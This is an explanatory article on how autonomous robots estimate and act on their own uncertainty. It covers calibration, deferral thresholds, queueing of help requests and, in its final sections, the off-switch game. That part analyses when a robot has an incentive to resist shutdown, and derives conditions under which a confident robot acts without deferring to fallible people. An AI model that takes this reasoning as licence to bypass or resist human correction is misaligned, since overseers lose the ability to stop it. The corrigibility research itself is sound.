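# How much an autonomous robot should doubt itself, and how it can learn this from experience

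## What does it mean for a robot to doubt itself?

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions, without a person steering it. Examples include self-driving cars and the small wheeled robots that deliver parcels across a university campus. These robots act on incomplete information and sometimes fail. A robot's *doubt* is the probability its software assigns to the robot being wrong or failing. Its *confidence* is one minus its doubt, so a robot with 10% doubt about a delivery has 90% confidence in it. Doubt in this sense is a number that engineers can check against what happens next, and it doesn't require the robot to feel unsure.

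A delivery robot comes to a road crossing it has never used. A hedge hides the road to its left, a car is coming from the right, and the customer lives on the far side. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot in much the same position. It had to cross a campus where some crosswalks gave a better view of the traffic than others, but its software had no variable for visibility.

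What the robot does at the kerb depends on its *policy*, the rule, usually learned, that turns what it perceives into actions. In the simulation by Basich and colleagues, the policy assigned an action to every possible situation, and the best policy had the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal. To compare costs, a robot must predict what each action leads to. It can do this with a *world model*, a learned model that might predict, for example, a 97% chance of reaching the far kerb and a 3% chance of stalling in the road. Whatever the robot does instead of acting, such as slowing down, looking again, stopping or asking, is its *fallback*. If a person then decides, the fallback is a *deferral*. Basich and colleagues defined four levels of human involvement: the person performs the action by hand, approves it beforehand, watches and can override it, or is absent.

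### What the robot can be wrong about

The robot at the hedge can be wrong in several ways at once. Its camera may have missed a cyclist. The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) lists hidden objects, new arrivals in the scene and sensor noise as sources of such errors. Its world model may overestimate the grip of its wheels on wet paint. It may wrongly expect the driver to brake. The opposite kerb may be too high for it to climb, even if the road is clear. And its owner may have wanted it to wait for a signal, even if that made the parcel late.

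Suppose the robot gives these five failures probabilities of 2%, 3%, 4%, 1% and 1%, that they are independent, and that any one of them spoils the trip. Its confidence in a successful trip is then 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 89%. More than one trip in ten would be spoiled, even though each failure is unlikely on its own. Real failures are rarely independent. For example, a low sun can dazzle both the robot's camera and a driver, so that they fail to see each other at the same time.

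Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, divide a machine's self-confidence along similar lines, using the example of a doughnut truck that has to avoid a motorcycle gang. They ask whether the truck has understood its user, whether its model fits the world, whether its planning program has found a good plan, whether the likely outcomes are acceptable, and what its past record shows. Even with a good model, the planning program can choose a poor route if it has too little computing time. The answers to these questions can also differ, since a truck that understands its orders and plans flawlessly may still face a road network with no safe route. The truck's past record is more a source of evidence about the other four questions than a separate thing it could be wrong about.

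A statement of doubt must also specify what is in doubt. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, point out that a robot cannot assess its ability without a performance standard. For instance, the same crossing deserves more doubt if a late parcel counts as a failure. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied large neural networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. They measured confidence by the probability that the network gave to its next movement. That probability can stay high after the task has failed beyond repair, and the robot may still be right about its next turn even though its parcel has fallen off in the road.

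### Ignorance and chance

Some of the robot's doubt would disappear if it had more information. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare guessing whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give each answer a 50% probability in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only their doubt about the word. Doubt that comes from lack of knowledge is *epistemic*, and doubt that comes from chance is *aleatoric*. At the crossing, the robot could find out whether fast traffic comes round the bend behind the hedge, but whether this particular driver will brake is largely chance.

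A single probability doesn't show how much the robot still has to learn. Suppose the robot has tried to cross a familiar road 1,000 times and succeeded 900 times, and has tried a newer road ten times and succeeded nine times. It can report a 90% chance of success on both. After one more failure on each, its estimate falls to 89.9% for the familiar road and 81.8% for the newer one. How much it has left to learn might not matter if it had to cross immediately, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant. It matters when the robot can wait, because a second look is worth the time only if the robot can learn something from it.

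The line between ignorance and chance depends on what the robot can observe. Suppose half the crossings on the campus are open, and the robot crosses them successfully 99% of the time, while the other half lie behind hedges, and it succeeds 81% of the time. A robot with no variable for hedges records a 10% failure rate that looks like chance. Basich and colleagues note that a supervisor's consistent answers can look random to such a robot. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), a follow-up, the robot has to add crosswalk visibility to its model before it can predict those answers well, and part of the apparent chance becomes learnable. But Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that each added feature makes the model harder to fit, so aleatoric doubt shrinks while epistemic doubt grows until more data arrive.

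More data of the usual kind may not help at all. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved this with a simple example. All the learner's data come from place A, where the outcomes are coin flips. At place B, a hidden bit that has no influence on A fixes the outcome. However many outcomes the learner collects at A, its doubt about B stays at one full bit, but a single observation at B removes it. A robot that has only ever used crossings with traffic lights has a milder version of this problem, since real crossings share such things as wheel grip and driving habits, while Young's two places share nothing. It learns little about the hedge from its thousandth set of lights, but it would learn a good deal from a few attempts there or an afternoon of watching. Young also showed that if one in a thousand samples comes from B, the learner needs roughly a thousand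 samples before it gains much.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use these labels for several different mathematical quantities at once. For example, the "aleatoric" score in *TRIAGE* (2026), a method for controlling robots, measures how far a new observation lies from the usual ones, which other researchers would take as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. The method's practical idea is still sound despite this inconsistency. A strange observation triggers repairs to the robot's sensing, and a gap between predicted and actual motion triggers changes to its control. Across 21,324 detected objects, the two scores were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.048), so neither could have replaced the other.

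All these estimates depend on the world staying as it was. Hüllermeier and Waegeman imagine someone swapping the coin partway through a series of tosses, which makes the earlier tosses a poor guide to the next. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a robot learned from and those it now meets. For the delivery robot, the first snow and the week when the students come back are both distribution shifts. Its 90% may have been an excellent estimate in August but a poor one after either change.

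### Calibration and discrimination

A robot's confidence is *calibrated* if it agrees with the actual frequency of success: of the actions to which the robot gives 90%, about 90% succeed. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the condition for image and text classifiers, and Zollo and Zemel carry it over to robots, with success at the task in place of a correct label:

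$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

No finite record can test this at every value of *c*, so researchers sort the attempts into groups of similar confidence and compare averages. With invented figures for 200 crossings, the resulting reliability table looks like this:

| Stated confidence | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
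| 60% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 15 |
| 80% | 50 | 38 | 76% | 4 |
| 90% | 80 | 68 | 85% | 5 |
| 95% | 50 | 49 | 98% | 3 |

At 60%, 80% and 90% the robot is *overconfident*: its stated confidence lies above its success rate. At 95% it is *underconfident*. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of attempts in each row:

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{20 \times 15 + 50 \times 4 + 80 \times 5 + 50 \times 3}{200} = 5.25 \text{ points}$$

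That is 0.0525 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The gaps are absolute values, so underconfidence in one row cannot cancel overconfidence in another. With signed gaps, the sum would be 3.75 points, the difference between the robot's average confidence (85.75%) and its overall success rate (82%).

The figure is unreliable when the sample is small. A robot with a true success rate of 60% would succeed nine times or fewer in 20 attempts about one time in eight, so the worst row of the table may be due to bad luck. Zollo and Zemel used only simulation, with 500 trials for each set of tasks, because running enough trials on a physical robot would have cost too much.

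ECE does not measure *discrimination*, which a robot also badly needs. A robot has discrimination if it assigns more doubt to the attempts that fail than to those that succeed. On the campus with the hedges, a robot that reports 90% at every crossing succeeds 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero, but its reports give no information about which attempts will fail. A hedge-aware robot that reports 99% at open crossings and 81% at hidden ones also has an ECE of zero, but it does discriminate. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure received more doubt than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. The constant robot scores 0.5, no better than chance, and the hedge-aware one scores 0.75. Even the hedge-aware robot cannot tell which 19 of every 100 hidden crossings will fail.

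*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares confidence estimates for a model that completed roughly nine in ten simulated tabletop tasks. One baseline, like the constant robot, gave every attempt the same confidence, the average success rate. It had the lowest ECE, 0.017, but its AUROC for failures was 0.500. The paper's own method, which scores how closely the robot's situation resembles those in successful demonstrations, had a worse ECE of 0.062 but an AUROC of 0.876. Choosing by ECE alone would have meant picking the baseline, even though it could not tell failing attempts from successful ones.

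A robot can also have the opposite fault, where its confidence separates successes from failures but the numbers are wrong. When Zollo and Zemel averaged all the confidence values a robot had produced so far in a trial, the average separated successes from failures better. But near the end, almost none of the trials in the lowest-confidence group succeeded, though the robot's stated confidence was still high. This fault is easier to fix, because a correction fitted to past outcomes can replace the wrong numbers with right ones. The same correction can't help a robot that always reports the same confidence, since it has no differences to work from.

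The *Brier score* is sensitive to both faults. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The constant robot scores 0.090 and the hedge-aware robot 0.082. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the constant baseline scored 0.094 and their own method 0.068.

A *risk-coverage curve* shows how much discrimination helps once the robot may decline to act. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines *coverage* as the share of cases the system accepts, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those. Suppose the hedge-aware robot first accepts the crossings where its confidence is highest, then gradually adds the others. At 50% coverage it uses only open crossings and fails 1% of the time. It fails 7% of the time at 75% coverage and 10% at full coverage. The constant robot has the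 same confidence at every crossing, so it cannot rank them, and its curve is a flat line at 10%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, also uses a flat line as its baseline for rejecting cases at random. Confidence affects the curve only through the order it gives the cases, so a robot that reported 50% and 20% instead of 99% and 81% would have the same curve but be badly miscalibrated.

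Huang and colleagues measured how much a confidence score helps in practice, using 300 simulated attempts, 88.7% of which succeeded without help. When they used the score to choose 10% of the attempts for a brief handover to an expert controller, success rose to 94.7%. Handing over a random 9% raised it only to 89.7%. More help was not always better, as success was 92.0% at a help rate of 30%. They used the score to rank recordings of complete attempts, but a working robot has to decide partway through an attempt whether to hand over.

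### Doubt and caution

Doubt is a belief, and caution is how the robot acts on it. Bickford Smith and colleagues separate the two, as decision theory does. Beliefs are probabilities about what is true, a separate loss function gives how bad each result of each action would be, and the optimal action is the one with the lowest expected loss. Changing the losses may therefore change the action without changing the belief. With the same 10% doubt, the robot might reasonably cross an empty service lane, where failure means a stuck wheel, but wait at a road full of lorries. An action that is optimal in this sense can still turn out badly, because the calculation doesn't guarantee that the beliefs are true.

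People can also impose caution by rule. Basich and colleagues at first required their robot to get approval or hand over control at every crosswalk and door, whatever its software predicted. In the first episode, 45.8% of its actions needed approval and a person carried out another 12.5%. By episode 150, a person still carried out 12.5%, but the robot did the other 87.5% unsupervised. The robot gained this autonomy through the supervisor's answers, so a supervisor who underrated it could have kept it asking for approval much longer.

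*Timidity* means stopping or asking more often than the risk of acting justifies. It can result from underconfidence or from too strict a *threshold*, the confidence below which the robot does not act on its own. A robot at an open crossing may correctly estimate a 99% chance of crossing safely and still wait all afternoon because its threshold is 99.9%. Better calibration would not help, since its estimate is already correct. An overconfident robot with a strict threshold can stop just as often. To tell the two robots apart, an observer would need their stated confidence and a record of how their attempts turned out.

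## How much doubt should make a robot stop or ask?

The robot that waited all afternoon at an open crossing had a threshold of 99.9%, and whether that was too strict depends on what a failure would have cost. Let *p* be the probability that the robot succeeds if it acts alone, *C*<sub>fail</sub> the cost of a failure and *C*<sub>ask</sub> the cost of asking a person. Suppose for now that success costs nothing and that the person always solves the problem. If the robot acts, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>fail</sub>. If it asks, it pays *C*<sub>ask</sub> for certain. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>fail</sub> is less than *C*<sub>ask</sub>, which rearranges to:

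$$p > 1 - \frac{C_{\text{ask}}}{C_{\text{fail}}}$$

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be in seconds, money or any other common unit. If a failure costs 20 times as much as a question, the threshold is 95%. In an empty service lane, where a stuck wheel might cost only twice as much as a question, the threshold is 50%. On a road full of lorries, where a failure might cost as much as 10,000 questions, it is 99.99%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule with a cost of declining that varies from case to case. If a question costs as much as a failure, the threshold is zero and the robot has no reason to ask.

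### Chow's rule

The rule comes from machines that read bank cheques. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, derived it in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), which Ashok Agrawala later reprinted in the collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). A worn 4 can look like a 9, and the machine could either name the likeliest character or reject the pattern. Chow assigned a cost to a correct reading (*w*<sub>c</sub>), a rejection (*w*<sub>r</sub>) and a misreading (*w*<sub>m</sub>), and proved that the cheapest policy is to reject whenever the likeliest character has a probability below

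$$\beta = \frac{w_m - w_r}{w_m - w_c}$$

With *w*<sub>c</sub> = 0 this is 1 − *w*<sub>r</sub>/*w*<sub>m</sub>, the same threshold as the robot's.

In a second paper, from 1970, Chow worked out how many errors each rejection prevents. Rejected patterns went to a second scan or a human inspector, much as a robot looks again or asks. The machine would have read some of the rejected patterns correctly, including most of those near the threshold. If a robot asks whenever its confidence is below 95%, every 100 questions it asks just below that threshold prevent about five failures. If one failure is as bad as 20 questions, preventing those five failures makes up for asking the 100 questions. Chow also showed that the error rate cannot exceed one minus the threshold, here 5%, as long as the probabilities are correct.

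In *DreamLedger*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) use the same form for robots that can either rely on a predicted outcome or look again. For a robot arm that pushed objects around a table, they measured the time lost as 4.0 seconds for a look and 21.7 seconds for a failed prediction, which gives a threshold of 1 − 4.0/21.7, or about 82%. These figures include only time, so an arm that handled glassware would need a stricter threshold. For their main simulated experiments, they chose the threshold from past outcomes instead.

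### What a wrong probability costs

The rule needs the true probability of success, but the robot has only its own estimate. Take a question that costs 1 and a failure that costs 20, so that the threshold is 95%:

| Stated confidence | True probability | Robot's choice | Expected cost | Cost of the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | acts | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 99% | asks | 1 | 0.2 |
| 99% | 96% | acts | 0.8 | 0.8 |
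| 60% | 90% | asks | 1 | 1 |

The overconfident robot in the first row loses 1 per decision, and the underconfident robot in the second loses 0.8. The other two are also miscalibrated, the last by 30 points, but they lose nothing because their stated and true probabilities lie on the same side of the threshold. When the two lie on opposite sides, the loss is *C*<sub>fail</sub> times the distance between the true probability and the threshold. For the first row, that is 20 × 0.05 = 1.

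Expected calibration error, which counts every gap, can therefore be a poor guide to the robot's losses. In the previous section's table of 200 crossings, the largest gap was 15 points, at a stated confidence of 60%. With a threshold of 95%, that gap is harmless because the robot rightly asks at those crossings. The smallest gap was 3 points, at a stated confidence of 95%. The robot also asks at those crossings, because its confidence is not above the threshold, but it would have succeeded 98% of the time. It loses 1 each time it asks, whereas acting would have lost 0.4 on average, so over 50 crossings it loses 30 more than it would have by acting.

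One overconfident decision can do far more harm than one underconfident decision. A needless question wastes at most 1, while a robot that acts when it is certain to fail incurs a loss of 20 instead of 1. This favours caution when the robot knows little about its own accuracy. But small losses add up. A robot that asks at 1,000 crossings where it would have succeeded 99% of the time wastes 800, as much as an overconfident robot wastes in 800 decisions like the one in the first row.

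In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to determine whether their probability of being right exceeds a threshold, without estimating the probability itself. If the penalty is 0.2 for declining and 1 for an error, the threshold is 80%, and the decision is the same whether the probability is 88% or 96%. The drawback for a robot is that such a classifier fits only one ratio of penalties. A robot that goes from a quiet lane to a busy road needs a new threshold, and a calibrated probability works with any threshold.

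Another remedy is to correct the threshold instead of the probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of data. A robot that is overconfident only at hedges could have a stricter threshold there and keep the usual one elsewhere. This works only if its engineers know where the errors are.

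Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, measured the effect of relying on a bad confidence score in language models that could pass questions to human experts. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed served as its confidence. One policy treated this share as the true probability of being right. On mathematics questions, where the share was a useful guide to accuracy, the policy was competitive with a method that learned the real accuracy from the experts' answers. On medical questions, accuracy hardly varied with the share until all 20 answers agreed, and even then the smaller of the two models was right only 68% of the time. On these questions, the policy's excess loss, compared with a policy given the real accuracies, was 20 to 65 times that of the best learning method.

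### Fallible people and dangerous stops

The simple rule treats a question as a sure way to avoid failure. Suppose instead that the person's decision leads to success with probability *q*. Asking then costs *C*<sub>ask</sub> + (1 − *q*) × *C*<sub>fail</sub>, and the robot should act when

$$p > q - \frac{C_{\text{ask}}}{C_{\text{fail}}}$$

If the costs stay the same and the person is right 97% of the time, the threshold falls from 95% to 92%. *q* should be the person's success rate in this particular case, which may be much lower than their average. An operator who sees only the robot's camera image, with the same hedge blocking the view, may do no better than the robot. In that case *q* equals *p*, and asking adds a cost without reducing the risk.

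*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reviews evidence that human operators can also introduce errors and interruptions. It describes search-and-rescue trials in which Robinson and colleagues compared robots working with people to robots working alone. The operators helped when they directed robots to cover the ground better, but some of their interventions were unnecessary or harmful. All the operators were experts, so the trials don't show how well novices would do.

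Stopping to ask can be dangerous. Let *s* be the probability that the robot comes to harm while it waits, and count that harm as equal to any other failure. If the person it asks is always right, the threshold becomes 1 − *s* − *C*<sub>ask</sub>/*C*<sub>fail</sub>. Suppose the robot is 90% confident of reaching the far side of a road. At the kerb, where waiting is safe, its threshold is 95%, so it should ask. In the middle of the road, where stopping might carry a 10% risk of a collision, the threshold is 85%, so it should keep going. A robot that may need help should therefore ask before it leaves the kerb.

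### The queue at the help desk

A question also takes time, and how much depends on who else is asking. Suppose a company runs a help desk that can answer 100 requests an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive independently and at random, the desk answers them one at a time, and the time each answer takes varies randomly around its average. If the desk can answer μ requests an hour and receives λ, the mean time from request to answer is

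$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

The wait is 1.2 minutes at 50 requests an hour and 12 minutes at 95. Above 100, the desk can't keep up, so the wait grows without limit.

Small changes in how often robots ask for help can have a large effect on the desk that answers them. A fleet that makes 5,000 decisions an hour and asks about 1% of them sends 50 requests an hour. If heavy rain raises the share to 1.9%, the desk receives 95 requests an hour and the wait becomes ten times as long. At 2.1%, it receives 105 but can answer only 100, so the backlog grows by five requests every hour.

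To see how this affects the threshold, suppose that each request takes 0.4 worth of a person's time and the robot loses 0.5 for each minute it waits. At 50 requests an hour, the total loss from a question is then 1, as in the earlier example. The loss from a failure is still 20.

| Requests per hour | Mean time to an answer | Threshold, counting the robot's own wait | Waiting added across the fleet by one more request | Threshold, counting the whole fleet's wait |
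|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 min | 95% | 2.4 min | 92% |
| 80 | 3 min | 90.5% | 15 min | 60.5% |
| 90 | 6 min | 83% | 60 min | don't ask |
| 95 | 12 min | 68% | 240 min | don't ask |

At 95 requests an hour, a robot that asks for help waits 12 minutes, but its request adds four hours of waiting across the fleet because it also delays the robots behind it. A robot that considers only its own wait may still ask. If every robot sets its threshold this way, the fleet asks too much. In this example, the company should reduce requests or hire more people long before the desk is fully busy.

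Saketos and colleagues proved a more exact version of the rule for their language models and experts. Their best policy also has a threshold, equal to one minus the ratio of the marginal penalty for a request to the penalty for an error. The marginal penalty includes the delay the request causes later. The threshold falls as the queue grows. In their main experiments, the penalties were 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting, so the simple rule would have set the threshold at 75%. Because the experts were slow, the best policy's threshold never exceeded about 69%, even with an empty queue.

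A low average workload can hide long waits for help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often single robots needed a person's help while they practised handling objects, and estimated that ten robots would keep one operator busy 8.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the task. The paper notes that these figures don't limit how many robots may call at once or how long they may wait. If all ten call at once, the last must wait while the operator helps the other nine. Robots are likely to call together when they share a cause of doubt, as they did when a blackout put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025. The simple queue formula assumes that requests are independent, so it underestimates the wait in these cases.

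*A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) shows the effect in simulated hospital deliveries. With human porters alone, 6.6% of deliveries were late or incomplete, and the porters were busy 47% of the time. When the simulation included the staff time that robots need, every robot fleet had more late deliveries than the porters alone. Daily staff support rose from about 29 minutes with one robot to nearly 100 with four, on the paper's normalized scale. Much of this time went to loading, receiving and cleaning, so the result is more about robots' dependence on staff in general than about their requests for advice.

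The order in which people answer agents' questions also matters. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, studied several software agents that share one person. They proved that no ranking based on each agent's own situation is always optimal, because the best question to answer first depends on all the others waiting. In 864 simulated cases, their method, which estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules. They also found that an agent with other work to do can gain from asking earlier, since it can work while it waits. This applies to a warehouse robot that can set a doubtful item aside and sort the next one, but not to a delivery robot stuck at the kerb.

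### When an answer is worth having

A robot that doubts whether it should cross can often look again before it asks anyone. Decision theorists judge such a step by its *value of information*, the expected benefit of choosing an action after seeing the result instead of before. The robot should look again if this value outweighs the drawbacks of looking, such as delay. If every possible result would lead to the same action, the value is zero.

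With the same costs of 1 and 20, a robot that is 90% confident would ask, at a cost of 1. Suppose a step forward would give it a better view, with an 80% chance of raising its confidence to 99% and a 20% chance of lowering it to 54%. At 99% it crosses, at an expected cost of 0.2, and at 54% it asks, at a cost of 1. The average cost is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36, so the look is worth 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

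Now suppose the robot is 99% confident, and looking could only raise this to 99.5% or lower it to 96%. It would cross either way, so looking wouldn't help it decide, even though it would give the robot a more accurate probability. Asking a supervisor who approves every request is also useless, because the answer can't change what the robot does.

Information tends to be worth most near the threshold. If a look could show for certain whether the crossing would succeed, it would be worth 0.95 to a robot that is 95% confident and 0.19 to one that is 99% confident. At 50% it would be worth 0.5, because the robot would still have to ask half the time.

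The source of the doubt affects which fallback can help. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) separates ambiguous cases from novel ones, which roughly matches the earlier distinction between chance and ignorance. If the robot meets an unfamiliar machine in the road, a second look may not help, but a person might recognise it at once. If the doubt is about whether a driver will brake, the person may not know either, and it is more useful to wait for the car to pass. In novel cases, the robot's estimate of *p*, which the threshold rule depends on, may also be unreliable.

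Looking again usually helps less each time. Wang and colleagues give a formula for an agent that searches old records for a missing fact, and it also fits a robot trying to see round a hedge. Suppose there is an 80% chance that some spot nearby offers a clear view, and that if there is one, each attempt has a 50% chance of finding it. The first attempt has a 40% chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that there is no such spot, so the chance falls to 33% on the second attempt, 25% on the third and 17% on the fourth. At some point asking becomes the better choice. The robot can also keep looking while it waits for an answer, and withdraw the question if the view clears so that the person can help another robot.

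Li and colleagues point out that a robot arm may have to move its camera or touch an object to learn more, which takes time and may disturb the scene. The robot at the hedge may end up in the road if it steps forward for a better view.

An answer can also be useful later, so a question that isn't worth asking for today's crossing alone may be worth asking if the robot uses that crossing every day and learns from the answer. The learning method of Saketos and colleagues takes this into account by assuming the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far, so the robot asks more often while it has few answers and less often as evidence of good performance builds up.

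## Why should a robot doubt that it knows what people want?

The threshold rule assumes the robot knows how bad a failure would be. That depends on what people want, which a robot has to infer and can get wrong. Suppose a delivery robot could safely cross a road before the signal changes, and expects its owner to be glad that the parcel arrives earlier. The owner might care far more about complaints from the neighbours than about a few minutes' delay. Better cameras wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the crossing would go as planned. The owner could still prevent the crossing by stopping the robot, as long as the robot allows itself to be stopped.

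In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a robot has a reason to let people switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason not to, since it usually can't reach the goal once it is off. Stuart Russell, a co-author, has summed this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off.

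### The off-switch game

The game has a robot, a person and one action that the robot is considering. The action has a value *U* to the person, positive if it would leave them better off and negative if it would leave them worse off. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a belief about it, expressed as a probability distribution. The robot aims only to produce as much value for the person as it can. It moves first, and it can act at once without asking the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

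| Robot's choice | Value if the person would switch it off | Value if the person would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | *U* |
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus that of the best alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action of value *U*, and 𝔼 is an average over the robot's belief. The robot should wait if Δ is positive.

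The paper's first theorem concerns a perfectly rational person, who allows every good action and stops every bad one. In that case

$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\}$$

Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Suppose the early crossing has a 90% chance of being worth 1 to the owner and a 10% chance of being worth −5. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Waiting has an expected value of 0.9, because the owner stops the robot in the bad cases. Δ is therefore 0.5, the expected harm the owner prevents. It is also the value of information from the previous section, since the robot learns from the owner's decision whether *U* is positive.

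A more confident robot gains less by waiting. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 99.9%, acting is worth 0.994 and waiting 0.999, so Δ falls to 0.005. If the robot is completely certain, Δ is zero, and it has no reason either to wait for a rational person or to bypass them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that even a highly confident robot has no incentive to disable its off switch if the person is rational. The incentive appears only if the person can make mistakes or if asking the person has some drawback. Two news accounts from 2017 missed this. ZME Science reported that a robot with high confidence would never let the person switch it off, and BGR described a confident robot that turned itself back on, which is not a possible move in the game. Because real people do make mistakes, the accounts describe real robots more accurately than they describe the theorem.

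The theorem also depends on the robot treating the person's decision as evidence. Suppose lightning had a 10% chance of switching the robot off while it waited, regardless of the action's value, and no person intervened. Waiting would then be worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, less than the 0.4 from acting at once. A person's use of the switch, unlike lightning, is evidence about *U* because it depends on *U*. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that an order to shut down is a credible signal of very bad outcomes to an agent that cares about human preferences. An agent that was badly confused about those preferences, or indifferent to them, would have much less reason to obey.

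### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing it well. They add that this argument is about limited reasoning, so it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

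They also derived a formula for the general case, in which the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

The variance σ² is larger when the robot is less certain. The slope π′ is the rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and 𝔼[π′] is the average slope over the robot's belief. *C* is a correction, in which the person overrules the robot's best guess, for example by stopping an action the robot expected to be good. The product |μ|Pr(*C*) is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections were unrelated to the action's value, and σ²𝔼[π′] is what it gains because they depend on that value. The toddler's decisions hardly depend on the value, so the slope is close to zero, and the car's σ is also small, which makes Δ negative.

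To see how many human mistakes a robot should tolerate, suppose that its belief has a mean of 1 and that the person makes the wrong decision at a fixed rate ε, whether the action is good or bad. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models human error this way, and its method works for any belief, not only bell curves.

With a standard deviation of 1, the robot is 84.1% confident that the action is good. If the person never errs, π jumps from 0 to 1 at *U* = 0, so the average slope is the height of the bell curve at that point, 0.242. The person would correct the robot 15.9% of the time, which gives Δ = 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083. If the person errs 10% of the time, π jumps only from 0.1 to 0.9, and the average slope falls to 0.8 × 0.242 = 0.194. The person would correct the robot more often, 22.7% of the time, because many of the corrections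 are mistakes. This gives Δ = 0.194 − 0.227 = −0.033, so the robot should act without asking.

The break-even error rate follows from *G*, the gain from asking someone who never errs. With a mean of 1, waiting is worth (1 − ε)(1 + *G*) − ε*G*, which exceeds the value of acting when

$$\varepsilon < \frac{G}{1+2G}$$

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Confidence that the action is good | Gain from asking someone who never errs | Error rate below which asking pays |
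|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 0.083 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 69.1% | 0.396 | 22.1% |

The robot's best guess about the action is the same in every row. Only its certainty changes, and that alone determines whether someone who errs 10% of the time is worth asking.

Whether the robot should ask also depends on the kind of mistakes the person makes. In the model of Wängberg and colleagues, asking is better if the expected harm the person prevents is greater than the expected benefit they block. With a standard deviation of 1, good outcomes add 1.083 to the expected value of acting and bad outcomes subtract 0.083. The robot should therefore ask a supervisor who misses half the bad actions and never stops a good one, but not one who catches every bad action and also stops 8% of the good ones. In the early crossing, the bad outcome is so much worse than the good one that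 the robot should ask a supervisor who catches every bad crossing, even if they also stop half the good ones.

A fixed error rate may be too pessimistic, since people tend to notice when a lot is at stake. The original paper assumed a "noisily rational" person, who allows an action with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*U*/β</sup>), where a larger β means more erratic decisions. For this model Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found a simple rule. The robot should wait if

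$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

If the mean and standard deviation are both 1, the robot should wait for anyone whose β is at most 0.5. A person with a β of 0.5 wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 12% of the time, and an action worth 3 about 0.25% of the time. If the standard deviation doubles, the robot can tolerate a β four times as large.

### How uncertain should the designer make it?

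A less certain robot has more reason to wait, so a designer might want to make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea by simulating a designer who programs a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows how preferences vary across customers, perhaps from market research, and the robot will get a noisy signal of what its own customer wants. The designer can make the robot less certain by having it treat that signal as noisier than it is.

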